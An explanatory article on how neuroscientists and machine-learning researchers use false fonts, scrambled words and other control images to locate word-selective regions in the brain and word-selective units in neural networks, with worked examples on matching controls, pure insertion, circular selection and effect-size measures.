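# False Fonts and Other Contrast Stimuli for Locating Category-Selective Units in Brains and Neural Networks

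## Functional localisers, the visual word form area and units in networks

A false font is a set of invented characters that look like letters but have no sound, name or meaning. Neuroscientists use strings of these characters as a control when they look for parts of the brain that respond more strongly to written words than to other images, and researchers now run similar searches in artificial neural networks. These searches use functional localisers, which are short standard tests that identify a region of cortex, or a set of artificial neurons, by its responses to different categories of image.

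Suppose a patch of cortex near the back of the brain responds strongly when a person sees the printed word "table" and weakly when the same person sees a photograph of a face. The patch may be selective for written words, or it may be selective for thin dark lines and play no special part in reading. Both explanations fit because the printed word is a row of thin dark strokes on a pale ground, full of sharp edges and corners, while the photograph is mostly soft shading. The same ambiguity arises for an artificial neuron in a network that processes images. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs a third image as a control, with similar strokes that do not form a word.

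Researchers look for such regions to learn how an ability breaks down into parts. In *Divide and conquer*, Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) defend localisers partly because finding a psychological theory's proposed components in separate patches of cortex is evidence for that theory over its rivals. Once a region is located, researchers can also test its role by intervention, since damage to a region that reading depends on should impair reading. With networks, the motive can be practical. Words placed inside a picture can mislead CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and in *Dyslexify*, Hufe and colleagues (2026) built "dyslexic" versions of CLIP that resist such manipulation much better.

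### What functional MRI measures

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen rather than recording neurons directly. When neurons become more active, they use more energy, and more oxygen-rich blood flows to the surrounding tissue. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen, and the scanner detects the difference. The review *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* therefore treats this blood-oxygen signal as a correlate of neural activity. The signal trails neural activity by seconds, so researchers often show images in blocks of a single category and measure the response to the whole block. For instance, Vin, Blauch and colleagues (2024), in *Visual word processing engages a hierarchical, distributed, and bilateral cortical network*, showed twelve images in a six-second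 block.

The scan divides the brain into voxels, small boxes of tissue that each yield one value at a time. In *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, Logothetis (2008) surveyed 300 highly cited studies and found an average voxel volume of 55 cubic millimetres. Logothetis gives a density of 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre for human cortex, so a voxel of that size holds 1.1 to 1.7 million neurons. (The review puts the total at 5.5 million, which does not fit its own density figure.) Newer scanners can use much smaller voxels, but even a cube 1.2 millimetres on a side holds about 35,000 to 50,000 neurons.

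A voxel's response therefore combines the responses of many neurons. If a voxel responds equally to words and faces, its neurons may each respond equally to both, or it may contain two intermingled populations, one preferring words and the other faces. A strong response can also reflect the input a region receives, including feedback from elsewhere in the brain, and not only the output it sends on. Logothetis describes experiments in monkeys in which the blood response stayed at full strength although the neurons had stopped firing, while electrical signs of incoming activity remained.

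### Why researchers locate regions in each person

Brains differ in shape, and the functional regions on their surfaces do not line up from person to person. Researchers traditionally warped every brain to a standard template, blurred the images and averaged them. *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging* reports that leading laboratories in the 1990s blurred by 8 millimetres, which was about as close as anyone expected corresponding areas to fall across people. Averaging works tolerably for a large region, but a small one may lie in a slightly different place in each brain, so that the average mixes tissue with quite different preferences.

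Saxe and colleagues compare finding a functional region of the brain to finding the Gulf Stream. The point where the current leaves the American coast can shift by as much as a hundred kilometres, so a ship's captain finds it by measuring water temperature rather than going to a fixed latitude and longitude. A functional localiser similarly finds a brain region by measuring its response. To find face-selective cortex, the researcher scans each participant while they look at faces and at objects, and marks the area that responds more to faces. The researcher then uses a separate scan of the same person to test hypotheses about that area. In one face region, Saxe and colleagues found a weaker preference for faces when they defined the region from a group average than when they defined it in each individual.

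The two scans have to be separate because measurements contain noise. If a researcher picks the voxels with the largest word response and then reports their response from the same scan, some of the reported effect is due to chance. Measuring the response in a second scan removes this bias. It also makes small effects easier to detect, because the researcher tests a handful of regions and no longer has to correct for tens of thousands of voxels.

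Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* that, to qualify as a localiser, a contrast must isolate some aspect of perception, movement or thought, produce a robust and repeatable response in single participants, and identify areas in roughly consistent places across people. Their own localiser compares sentences with lists of pronounceable nonsense words. They selected the 10 per cent of each participant's voxels with the highest t-values within broad zones they had derived from 220 other people. A t-value measures the size of a difference relative to its variability.

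The last two of these requirements are easy to check in the data. The first is a matter of interpretation, and it brings back the problem of "table" and the face. A contrast between words and photographs could pass both empirical checks, finding the same patch in the same person every time, and still leave open whether that patch is selective for reading or for fine lines. Saxe and her co-authors point out that a region can be a reliable landmark without being a coherent functional unit, and that some localised regions in the frontal and parietal lobes respond across a wide range of tasks.

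### The visual word form area

The region most studied with false fonts lies on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, along a fold called the occipitotemporal sulcus. Cohen, Dehaene and their colleagues named it the visual word form area (VWFA) in 2000. *The unique role of the visual word form area in reading* (Dehaene and Cohen, 2011) reviews the next decade of work and reports that the area's average position varies by only a few millimetres across studies, whether participants read an alphabet, Japanese syllabic signs or Chinese characters.

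That regularity is odd because humans could not have evolved a region for reading. Writing is too recent an invention, and too few people could read until the last century. Dehaene and Cohen propose that learning to read "recycles" cortex that already served to recognise objects and faces. Their main evidence is a comparison of adults who had never learned to read, adults who had learned late and adults who had learned at school. Written sentences produced little activity at the VWFA's position in adults who had never learned to read. Activity there increased with the number of words a person could read per minute, even in people who had learned as adults. The response to letter strings accounted for about half of the variation in reading speed, while the response to faces at the same spot fell slightly as literacy rose.

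Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their first year at school. This let them follow changes within each child's brain, which comparisons between groups of adults cannot show. In longitudinal studies of schoolchildren, specialisation for words begins within the first few months of schooling.

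People who lose the VWFA, usually through a stroke, tend to develop pure alexia. They speak, understand speech and write much as before, but can no longer recognise a written word at a glance. Many read letter by letter instead, so longer words take them more time. Some cannot name even single letters, yet still recognise faces and objects, and in some cases Arabic numerals. Dehaene and Cohen describe a comparison of six patients who had pure alexia with six who had lost part of their visual field but had no alexia. The spot where the two groups' lesions differed most coincided with the VWFA. In another patient, surgeons removed a very small piece of tissue from this part of the brain. Scans showed a response to words before the operation but not after it, and the patient began to read letter by letter. Electrical stimulation close to the region has also caused temporary alexia in a patient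 who could still name objects.

These cases make it hard to dismiss the VWFA's response to words as a by-product of activity elsewhere, but they are weaker evidence that the tissue serves reading alone. Strokes do not follow functional borders, some patients with pure alexia also have trouble with line drawings, and cutting the region's connections can cause alexia while leaving the region itself intact. Price and Devlin deny that neurons there are specifically tuned to writing. Dehaene and Cohen disagree, but they concede that the region responds to objects and faces even in fluent readers. They also concede that it responds particularly strongly to line drawings, which have many strokes and junctions, so its response to words may partly be a response to thin dark lines.

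The VWFA also appears to be a scatter of small patches rather than a single area. Zhan, Pallier and colleagues (2023), in *Does the visual word form area split in bilingual readers?*, scanned 21 readers of English and French at 7 tesla with 1.2-millimetre voxels. All 21 had word-preferring clusters in the expected neighbourhood, but the clusters were mostly under 10 millimetres across and overlapped little from person to person. Blurring and averaging the data in the usual way therefore erased the VWFA from its usual place and left only a cluster further forward. Participants had a mean of 6.4 word-preferring clusters around the left fusiform gyrus, the ridge of cortex beside the sulcus, and 1.1 around the right. The older finding of a stable position can still be right, since a blurred average may peak reliably in the middle of scattered patches, but it is a poor guide to where the patches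 lie in a given reader.

Zhan and colleagues defined these clusters by comparing words with faces, bodies, houses and tools. They also showed participants false fonts in the same session, but did not use these to define the clusters.

Other researchers group the patches into two subregions, a posterior VWFA-1 and an anterior VWFA-2. Vin and colleagues summarise evidence that VWFA-1 connects directly to early visual cortex, while VWFA-2 connects more strongly to language areas. Studies of individual differences must locate these subregions in each person. *Small or absent Visual Word Form Area is a trait of dyslexia* searched for both in 90 children with and without dyslexia, at each of up to five scanning sessions per child. Using standard coordinates instead would have assigned a VWFA to every child, including any who had none.

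### From voxels to units

An artificial neural network that processes images performs its calculations in layers. Its input is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. Each unit, or artificial neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, for example one that turns every negative value into zero. The result, called the unit's activation, is passed to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final layer produces useful outputs. To record a unit's response to the word "table", a researcher runs an image of the word through the network and saves the unit's activation.

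Most vision networks apply the same weights at many places in the image, so each unit produces many activations per image. In a convolutional network, each output channel applies one filter across the whole image and produces a map of activations. A transformer, the design behind most current vision-language models, divides the image into small squares and computes a separate list of activations for each. The researcher has to reduce each unit's activations to a single number, for example by averaging over positions or taking the maximum. A unit that responds strongly to one letter in a corner will score high if the researcher takes the maximum but low if they take the average.

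The localiser can be used on a network almost unchanged once each unit has one number per image. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) gave language models the sentences and nonsense strings that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language regions. They recorded activations at the output of every transformer block, the repeating module these models are built from. A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 values per block has 131,072 of these units, and they kept the ones with the largest t-values for sentences over nonsense.

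Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did the same with pictures in *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*. They took an existing human localiser for the VWFA, which uses images of written words, scrambled words, faces and objects, and applied it to several vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. They ranked each model's units by how reliably they responded more strongly to words than to the other three categories. The units they studied most closely are in the part of the model that generates text, after the initial visual processing, so they resemble the VWFA in function but not in position.

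Functional localisers work under very different conditions in neural networks than in brains. A trained network with fixed weights gives the same activation every time it processes the same image, apart from trivial rounding differences, so all the variability in a unit's t-test comes from differences between images. A voxel's value also varies with head movement and lapses in attention, which is why Zhan and colleagues had their participants watch for an occasional star. Researchers can also record every unit in a network separately, without blurring from blood vessels or neighbouring cells.

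Neuroscientists can check the result of a brain localiser against anatomy. They look for the visual word form area in a particular stretch of cortex and grow suspicious if it turns up somewhere else. A network has no such landmarks, and a ranking of 131,072 units always has a top 1 per cent, even if none of them has much preference for words.

Scanner time limits how many images a person can see, but not how many a network can be given. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each model 240 sentences and 240 nonsense strings, whereas a participant in the study by Tuckute and colleagues read 48 of each in a given version of the test. A researcher could give a network thousands, or draw a hundred different false fonts where a scanning session has room for one. Earlier strings also don't change how a network with frozen weights responds to later ones, whereas a person shown a thousand false-font strings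 may tire or start to see letters in the shapes.

Researchers can also ablate units, usually by setting their activations to zero, and see what the network can no longer do. Neurologists have had to study damage from strokes and operations wherever it occurred, but ablation lets the experimenter choose the exact units and restore them afterwards. Removing any large set of units might do some harm, so Honarmand and her co-authors also ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen units as a control. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a comparison with the units that were least active during the task.

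## From a difference in response to a claim of selectivity

A localiser gives a researcher a difference in response: a voxel or unit responded more strongly to words than to some other images. The claim that it is selective for words goes further and rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The words and the control images differ only in category.
2. Adding the category leaves all other processing of the image unchanged.
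3. The researcher did not pick the unit because of noise.

If all three are true, only the category can explain the difference, so the unit responds to words as such. But the difference can be large even if any one of them is false.

### Matching the images

No two sets of images differ only in category. Even a well-made false font differs from real letters in how often the viewer has seen it. A researcher can address a rival explanation, such as a preference for fine lines, by matching the control images to the words on the relevant property. Each match addresses only one explanation, so most researchers use several controls.

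Saxe and colleagues describe an example from research on scenes. In 1998 Epstein and Kanwisher found a patch of cortex that responded much more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. A furnished room has both a spatial layout and many objects, and either could have caused the response. Epstein and Kanwisher therefore ran a second experiment with furnished rooms, the same rooms emptied, and the furniture rearranged at random without the room. Empty rooms produced as strong a response as furnished ones, so the layout was enough to explain the response.

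A researcher who uses several controls has to decide how to combine them. The table gives invented mean responses for three units. The first four categories are those of the human localiser that Honarmand and colleagues used on vision-language models.

| Unit | Words | Faces | Objects | Scrambled words | False fonts | Words minus average of faces, objects and scrambled words | Words minus false fonts |
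|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

All three units score 6 when the researcher pools faces, objects and scrambled words into one average, so ranking them by that score can't separate them. Only unit B also responds more to words than to false fonts. Unit C responds as strongly to scrambled words as to intact ones, which the researcher could have seen without false fonts by comparing words with each control separately. The pooled average hid this because C's low responses to faces and objects offset its high response to scrambled words. Unit A responds more to words than to faces by 6, objects by 5 and scrambled words by 7, so no analysis of the first four categories would show that it isn't selective for words.

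Adding false fonts to the pool does not solve the problem. The four controls then average 5.5 for A and C and 4 for B, so the scores for A, B and C are 4.5, 6 and 4.5. B now ranks first, but A and C still appear clearly selective for words. A safer rule is to score each unit by its response to words minus its largest response to any single control. This gives 0 for A and C and 5 for B, whose largest control response is to objects.

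This rule can miss truly selective units. If four independent comparisons each have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, such a unit passes all four only 41 per cent of the time. Failing a comparison is also weak evidence that two responses are equal. Friston and Henson (2006) point out in *Commentary on Divide and conquer* that a standard significance test can fail to find an effect but can never establish that there is none. To conclude that a unit responds equally to words and false fonts, a researcher needs an estimate precise enough to rule out any difference that would matter.

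Unit B has passed every test in the table, but it may still be selective for familiar letters rather than for words. Distinguishing these two possibilities would require strings of real letters that do not form words.

### Pure insertion

Even with perfectly matched images, subtracting one response from another makes sense only if the extra process adds to what was already happening without changing it. Psychologists call this assumption pure insertion, and it goes back to Donders, who timed people on two tasks that differed by one mental step and took the difference as the duration of that step. Early brain-imaging studies applied the same method to blood flow. They added a process to a task, subtracted the activity of the simpler task and attributed the remainder to the added process. *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), a review by researchers who had worked in this way, calls that attribution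 "our first misconception".

The review objects that the new process may change the old ones or set off others. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) reports a case from object naming. Recognising an object activates the inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, and this activation changed considerably when people also had to retrieve the object's name. Retrieving a name by itself did not activate the region.

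This is misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the region's response is 3 when a person sees an object and 6 when they also name it, but 1 when they see no recognisable object, whether or not they retrieve a name. A researcher might subtract 3 from 6 and report the difference as the region's response to name retrieval, even though retrieving a name adds nothing when the person sees no recognisable object.

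The experiment in the 1996 paper could reveal this because it had a factorial design, which presents every combination of two or more factors. This lets the researcher calculate the interaction, which is the difference between two differences. In the invented example, naming adds 3 when there is an object and 0 when there is not, so the interaction is 3, rather than the 0 expected under pure insertion.

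The same problem arises for artificial units, because most of them apply a threshold. Suppose a unit adds up its inputs, subtracts 4 and turns any negative result into 0. Dark strokes contribute 3 to its input and familiar letters contribute another 3. A false font, which has only the strokes, then produces a response of 0, while a word produces 2. This difference depends on the strokes as well as the letters, although subtracting one response from the other suggests that strokes are irrelevant. If the researcher prints the word in pale grey, so that the strokes contribute only 1, the response to the word is also 0. Showing words and false fonts at both contrasts would reveal this interaction. A careful claim that the unit prefers words has to include the condition that the strokes are dark enough.

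Researchers cannot always fill every cell of a factorial design. They can show strokes without a word, but they cannot show a printed word without visible form, so they have to vary the form instead of removing it. The interaction can also be hard to interpret. In *A comment on Sternberg (2011)*, Henson (2011) concludes that if the measurement or the processing is non-linear, even a cross-over interaction, where one factor reverses the effect of the other, does not settle whether more than one processing module is at work. For example, if the blood-oxygen signal levels off at high activity, two processes that simply add up in the neurons may appear to interact in the scan. In a neural network, researchers can read the activations directly, which removes the distortion from measurement, but the processing is still non-linear.

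### Selection by noise

The remaining premise concerns how the researcher found the unit. A scan measures tens of thousands of voxels, and some will show a strong response to words by chance. Saxe and colleagues call a common way of exploiting this "voxel-sniffing". The researcher predicts that a region will respond more to one condition than another, searches the neighbourhood for the voxel with the largest difference, and presents that voxel's responses as support for the prediction.

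The general error is using the same data to select voxels and to test them, when the test is not independent of the selection. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls this "double dipping". It examines all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and finds at least one such analysis in 42 per cent of them. Another 14 per cent did not give enough detail to judge. It does not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the faulty analysis was sometimes incidental and the distortion may often have been small.

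To see how large it could be, they ran standard analyses on artificial data. In one simulation that bears directly on false fonts, they created a region of 100 voxels that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D, and then added noise. They located the region with the contrast A minus D, using a strict statistical threshold, and compared A with B in the same data. The true difference was zero, but at the 5 per cent level the test found a significantly stronger response to A in 20 of 100 runs, when it should have done so in about 5.

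Now let A stand for words, B for false fonts and D for objects. A researcher who finds a region by comparing words with objects, and then compares words with false fonts in the same scan, will tend to find a preference for words over false fonts even if the region has none. Voxels were more likely to pass the first comparison if noise raised their response to words, and the same noise raises the word response in the second. This bias arises even though the region is real and false fonts are a sensible control.

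Another of their analyses shows how large the distortion can be. They selected voxels using all the data from an experiment before splitting the data into halves for training and testing a pattern classifier. The classifier seemed to identify both the category of object people were viewing and the task they were doing with over 90 per cent accuracy. It did about as well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. With independent selection, accuracy for the task fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75 per cent but remained significant.

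The usual fix is to split the data before selecting anything. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest using the odd-numbered runs of a scan to choose voxels and the even-numbered runs to measure them. In cross-validation, the researcher repeats this with different splits, so that nearly all the data are used for both selection and measurement. The researcher must select the voxels again for each split.

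A network with fixed weights has almost no measurement noise, but some of its units can still rank highest by chance in a particular sample of images. The word images may happen to be slightly darker than the others, or a unit may respond to a curve that appears in several of the chosen words. Even if none of a model's 131,072 units prefers words, about 131 will pass a one-sided test at the 0.1 per cent level. Running the same images again won't rule out these chance results, so the researcher needs to test the units on new words and new control images.

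### The 2006 debate over localisers

Researchers disagreed about whether to keep the selecting scan separate. Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) argued in *A critique of functional localisers* that a localiser often amounts to some cells taken out of a factorial design, and Saxe and colleagues defended localisers in reply. Suppose a researcher locates a face region by showing faces and objects during a memory task, then studies it by showing only faces during other tasks. Without objects in the other tasks, the researcher cannot tell whether the region's preference for faces depends on the task.

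Friston and Henson, who wrote the rejoinder, would include the localising comparison in the main experiment and cross it with the other factors. They would then use it to narrow the search for effects rather than average responses across all the voxels it selects.

Saxe and her co-authors accepted that factorial designs are the best way to study interactions, but not that they should replace separate localisers. They argued that measuring the localising effect with the same data used to locate the region would exaggerate it, and that testing every combination of factors would use scanning time on conditions nobody needs. Friston and Henson answered that no one would use an effect to constrain the search for that same effect. The effects of interest would be orthogonal to the localising effect, meaning that the two comparisons weight the conditions so that one does not bias the other. They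 compared this to the sum and difference of two independent numbers, which are independent of each other.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues later showed that this holds only under certain conditions. If a researcher selects voxels by the sum of their mean responses to words and to false fonts, and then tests the difference between those means, the selection does not bias the test as long as there are equally many images of each kind and the noise is equal and independent. With 40 word images and only 10 false fonts, it does. If σ² is the variance of a single response, the variance of the mean is σ²/40 for words and σ²/10 for false fonts. The covariance between the sum and the difference is then σ²/40 − σ²/10, or −0.075σ², rather than the zero that independence requires. Voxels with a high sum will tend to be those in which noise raised the false-font mean, which is the less certain of the two,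 so the test will underestimate any preference for words. Even in a balanced experiment, noise that carries over from one moment of an fMRI scan to the next can leave a small bias.

The two sides also disagreed about statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Saxe and colleagues cited a region that responds to pictures of bodies, and responded slightly more to body parts seen as someone else's than to parts seen from the viewer's own perspective. A whole-brain analysis of twelve people missed this effect, and two neighbouring regions that also responded to bodies did not show it. Friston and Henson replied that the gain in power comes from searching a smaller volume, which a whole-brain analysis can also do. They also argued that pooling all the data is more efficient than dividing them.

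Researchers still use functionally defined regions, although Friston and Henson expected them to disappear. Tuckute and colleagues, for example, published a language localiser in 2026. Separate data remain the simplest protection against circular selection, particularly when an experiment is unbalanced. But the objection about context still applies, because a localiser establishes a preference under one task and against one set of controls, and the researcher has to test whether it holds under others. Researchers who study a network have much less need to choose between the two approaches, because images are easy to obtain. They can run every combination of conditions and still keep a fresh set for the final test.

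### Two measures of the difference

A plentiful supply of images creates a different problem, which depends on how the researcher measures the difference. Let M₁ and M₂ be a unit's mean responses to words and to control images, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of those responses, and n the number of images in each condition. The t-statistic is

t = (M₁ − M₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

and d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is

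d′ = (M₁ − M₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2).

The t-statistic and d′ have the same numerator, the difference between the mean responses to the two sets of images. The t-statistic divides it by the standard error of that difference, which shrinks as the number of images in each set, n, grows. d′ divides it by the typical spread of responses to individual images. Using more images improves the estimate of this spread but does not reduce the spread itself. The two measures are related by t = d′ × √(n/2).

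At a d′ of 0.5, t is therefore about 1.6 with 20 images per condition and 5 with 200. A t of 1.6 would not normally count as significant, while a t of 5 would arise by chance about once in a million tests. Yet the unit is the same in both cases, and if its responses follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen word produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen control image about 64 per cent of the time. With 10,000 images per condition, even a d′ of 0.05 gives a t of 3.5, although a word would produce a stronger response than a control image only 51 per cent of the time.

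So a high t is good evidence that a difference exists but a poor measure of its size. This matters less when researchers rank units than when they select them by a threshold. If they test every unit on the same images, with equal numbers in each condition, t and d′ rank the units identically, so the top 1 per cent are the same units. If they instead keep every unit above a fixed t, the set grows with the number of images.

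*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (Lu, Doerig and colleagues, 2023) used d′ to look for units that prefer faces, places or tools, with 500 images of each. Its version of d′ divides by the plain average of the two spreads, which gives the same result when the spreads are equal. It compared each category with the other two combined, so the measure can hide the same kind of failure as the pooled score of unit C. A unit that responded strongly to faces and tools but not to places would still get a positive score for faces.

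A unit's d′ also depends on how varied the images are. Suppose a unit's mean response to words is 2 higher than its mean response to false fonts. If the images vary in size, position and typeface, the standard deviation of its responses within each category might be 4, giving a d′ of 0.5. If the researcher prints everything in one size at the centre of the image, the standard deviation might fall to 1, raising d′ to 2. Values from different experiments are therefore comparable only when the image sets vary to a similar degree.

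### Selective, exclusive, sensitive and necessary

Researchers make several claims about units that respond to words, and a localiser supports only some of them. A unit is sensitive to words if its response changes reliably when a word appears, even if other things change it too. All three units in the table are sensitive to words if they respond at 0 to a blank screen. A unit is selective for words if it responds more to words than to each of the stated controls, and only B does. A unit is exclusive if it responds only to words. None of the three is exclusive, since even B responds to objects at half strength.

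Brain regions that are selective for one category often respond to others too. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, examined a face-selective region in three people who had seen pictures of 720 kinds of things. When they compared nine kinds of face picture with nine kinds of object, they found the usual much stronger response to faces. But when they ranked all 720 kinds by response, the values declined gradually with no step between faces and the rest, and the top ten included animals and body parts.

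A region may respond to other categories without helping to recognise them. Saxe and colleagues describe studies in which the pattern of activity across a face region distinguished faces from other things but did not distinguish bottles from shoes.

A unit is causally necessary for reading if the person or network can no longer read without it, and measuring its responses cannot establish this. One reason is that two parts of the brain may each be able to do the same job. *Modules and brain mapping* gives an example with three patients. Damage to only the parietal cortex, or only a pathway through two deeper structures, the putamen and the insula, did not impair reading, but damage to both the cortex and the pathway did. A scan of a healthy reader could show activity in both even though the person could still read if only one of them were damaged.

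A lesion study can also miss such an arrangement. Suppose each of two areas independently has a 20 per cent chance of damage. If reading requires both areas, 36 per cent of patients will have trouble reading. If either area is enough, only 4 per cent will, and a researcher who looks at one area at a time may conclude that neither matters.

Networks can have spare capacity too. Lu and colleagues switched off half the units in the first layer of their network. The network kept 91 per cent of its original accuracy at recognising objects when that half came from areas where neighbouring units preferred similar line orientations, but only 58 per cent when it came from areas with more varied preferences.

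A unit can also be necessary for reading without being selective for words. Unit A responds equally to words and false fonts, perhaps because it detects strokes, and a network that cannot detect strokes cannot read. Ablating it might stop the network from reading and seem to confirm that the localiser had found a word unit. To check, the researcher can give the damaged network a task that requires detecting the same strokes but not reading, such as deciding whether two false-font strings are identical. If the network also fails this task, the unit's contribution is not specific to words.

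## What each kind of control stimulus removes

A printed word has strong contrast, a row of thin strokes, familiar letters, a pronunciation and a meaning. The table lists the common controls, roughly from coarse to fine, and shows which of these properties each control shares with words and which it lacks.

| Control | Shares with a printed word | Lacks | Explanation it excludes | Explanations it leaves open |
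|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank screen with a fixation mark | The setting and the task | Any image | Activity that is always present | A response to anything visible |
| Checkerboard | Strong contrast, sharp edges | Separate shapes, curves, anything to recognise | A response to contrast as such | Strokes, shapes, letters, language |
| Phase-scrambled word | Contrast at each spatial frequency and orientation | Lines, junctions, shapes | Overall contrast, coarse or fine texture | Lines, shapes, letters, language |
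| Block-scrambled word | Amount of ink, short pieces of stroke | Long contours, whole letters | Ink and fragments of stroke | Whole shapes, letters, language |
| Photographs of faces and objects | Something to recognise, often with a name | Rows of thin strokes, letters | A response to any recognisable image | Strokes, letters, spelling |
| Line drawings of objects | Thin lines, junctions, a name and a meaning | Spaced characters, letters, spelling | A response to lines or to nameable things in general | Rows of small shapes, letters, spelling |
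| False fonts | Strokes, junctions, spaced characters | Familiar letters, sound, meaning | The visual form of writing, as far as the match holds | Familiar letters, spelling, sound, meaning |
| Consonant strings | Real letters | Usual letter order, pronunciation, meaning | Familiarity of single letters | Common letter groups, sound, meaning |
| Pseudowords | Letters, plausible spelling, pronunciation | Meaning, familiarity as a whole | Letters, common letter groups, sound | Whole-word familiarity, meaning |

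From false fonts to consonant strings to pseudowords, each control keeps most of what the previous one shares with words and adds something. A photograph of a chair does not fit into this sequence. It shows something with a name and a meaning, which false fonts lack, but it lacks the row of strokes that false fonts share with words. A region that responded to anything with a name would respond more to words than to false fonts, but not more to words than to chairs, so a coarse control can rule out an explanation that a finer one leaves open.

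### Blank screens and checkerboards

Lerma-Usabiaga (2017), in *Multimodal MRI characterization of visual word recognition*, reviewed how laboratories locate the VWFA and found that they most often compare words with a blank screen or a fixation mark. The thesis tested that comparison and six others in 66 readers of Spanish. Words produced a reliable response along the whole underside of the left occipital and temporal lobes, and the response was strongest at the back, nearest the early visual areas. Even in the subdivision where the response was weakest, the participants' highest t-values averaged 4.69.

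A researcher who starts from the comparison with a blank screen therefore needs another way to narrow the search, such as a second contrast or coordinates from an earlier paper. Lerma-Usabiaga argues that this extra step determines where the researcher places the "VWFA", and that the blank-screen comparison adds nothing to it.

Checkerboards remove the response to strong contrast, but they have edges in only two orientations and contain nothing to recognise. In *Differential Sensitivity to Words and Shapes in Ventral Occipito-Temporal Cortex* (2007), Ben-Shachar, Dougherty and colleagues showed seven people words, line drawings and checkerboards to the left or right of the point they were looking at. A region at the back of the occipitotemporal sulcus, close to the VWFA's published position, responded more to both words and line drawings than to checkerboards. Its responses to words and drawings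 did not differ significantly, though seven people are too few to establish that they were equal. Comparing words only with checkerboards would not have revealed that drawings produced a similar response.

### Scrambled words

Scrambling rearranges the word image itself, so that the control keeps chosen measurements of the original. Phase scrambling keeps the spatial frequencies, which describe how much of an image's contrast lies in coarse patterns and how much in fine ones. It has four steps:

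1. A Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of gratings, which are patterns of smooth light and dark stripes. Each grating has a spatial frequency (the number of stripes across the image), an orientation, an amplitude (the strength of its contrast) and a phase (the position of its stripes).
2. The researcher leaves every amplitude as it is.
3. The researcher adds a random shift to each phase, so that every grating slides by a different amount.
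4. The inverse transform adds the gratings together again to make a new image.

Ben-Shachar and colleagues write the third step as

new phase = old phase + s × U,

where U is a random number between −π and π and s sets the strength of the scrambling. At s = 0 nothing changes, and at s = 1 the phases are completely random.

Randomizing the phases preserves an image's overall contrast and its balance between coarse and fine patterns, because both depend only on the amplitudes. It removes lines because a thin bright line on a dark ground appears only where the bright stripes of many gratings coincide. For example, if 100 gratings of amplitude 1, with 1, 2, 3, ..., 100 stripes across the image, all peak at the same point, they add up to 100 there and largely cancel elsewhere. If their phases are random, the sum fluctuates across the whole image. Only the first image contains a line, although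 both have the same root-mean-square value, a measure of contrast, of √50, or about 7.

Junctions disappear too, since they form where lines meet. *The role of invariant line junctions in object and visual word recognition* (2009) points out that recognising objects relies heavily on how lines meet, for example in a T or an L, so this is a serious loss for a control. The scrambled image also looks different in ways the amplitudes do not capture. A word leaves most of its background empty, while its fully scrambled version covers the frame with a cloudy texture. A region that prefers words to such textures may respond to any sharp line.

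Block scrambling has nearly the opposite strengths. Lerma-Usabiaga cut each word image into tiles of 10 by 10 pixels and shuffled them. This keeps the amount of ink identical and preserves short pieces of stroke inside the tiles. But it also breaks strokes at the tile borders, which adds sharp edges and alters the spatial frequencies. Large tiles can leave whole letters intact.

Zhou, Whitney and Strother (2019), in *Embedded word priming elicits enhanced fMRI responses*, showed eleven people words, faces, everyday objects and scrambled images. They defined each person's VWFA as the voxels in the expected stretch of cortex that responded more to words than to scrambled images, without requiring a stronger response to words than to faces or objects. The words filled a strip of about 5 by 1 degrees of visual angle and the other images a square of about 5 by 5, so the words and scrambled images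 also differed in size and outline. This contrast was enough to locate a region in which to compare different pairs of words, but it would be weak evidence that the region is selective for words.

### Words, drawings and false fonts in graded noise

In their main experiments, Ben-Shachar and colleagues used scrambling to vary how visible a shape was, rather than to make a single control. They set the noise level s to 1, 0.82, 0.72 or 0.3. At 0.3, no phase moves by more than 54 degrees, and the shape is easy to see. Nine people saw four-letter words at these levels, seven of them also saw line drawings, and six saw strings of four false-font characters. They reported the colour of the fixation mark, which did not require reading.

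In V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, the response stayed high at every noise level. This is expected if V1's overall response depends on the amplitudes, which scrambling does not change. In the posterior occipitotemporal sulcus, the response rose as the shape became visible, for all three kinds of image. The response to words rose while the image was still quite noisy, line drawings had to be clearer to have the same effect, and false fonts had to be clearer still. Ben-Shachar and colleagues describe this as a difference in sensitivity. The order was the same in both hemispheres.

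Graded noise can reveal differences that clean images hide, because the response levels off once a shape is clear. With the clearest images, the left region responded more to words than to drawings but the right region did not, so a researcher who had used only those images would have concluded that the difference was limited to the left. The full response curves, which cover all the noise levels, show a stronger response to words on both sides.

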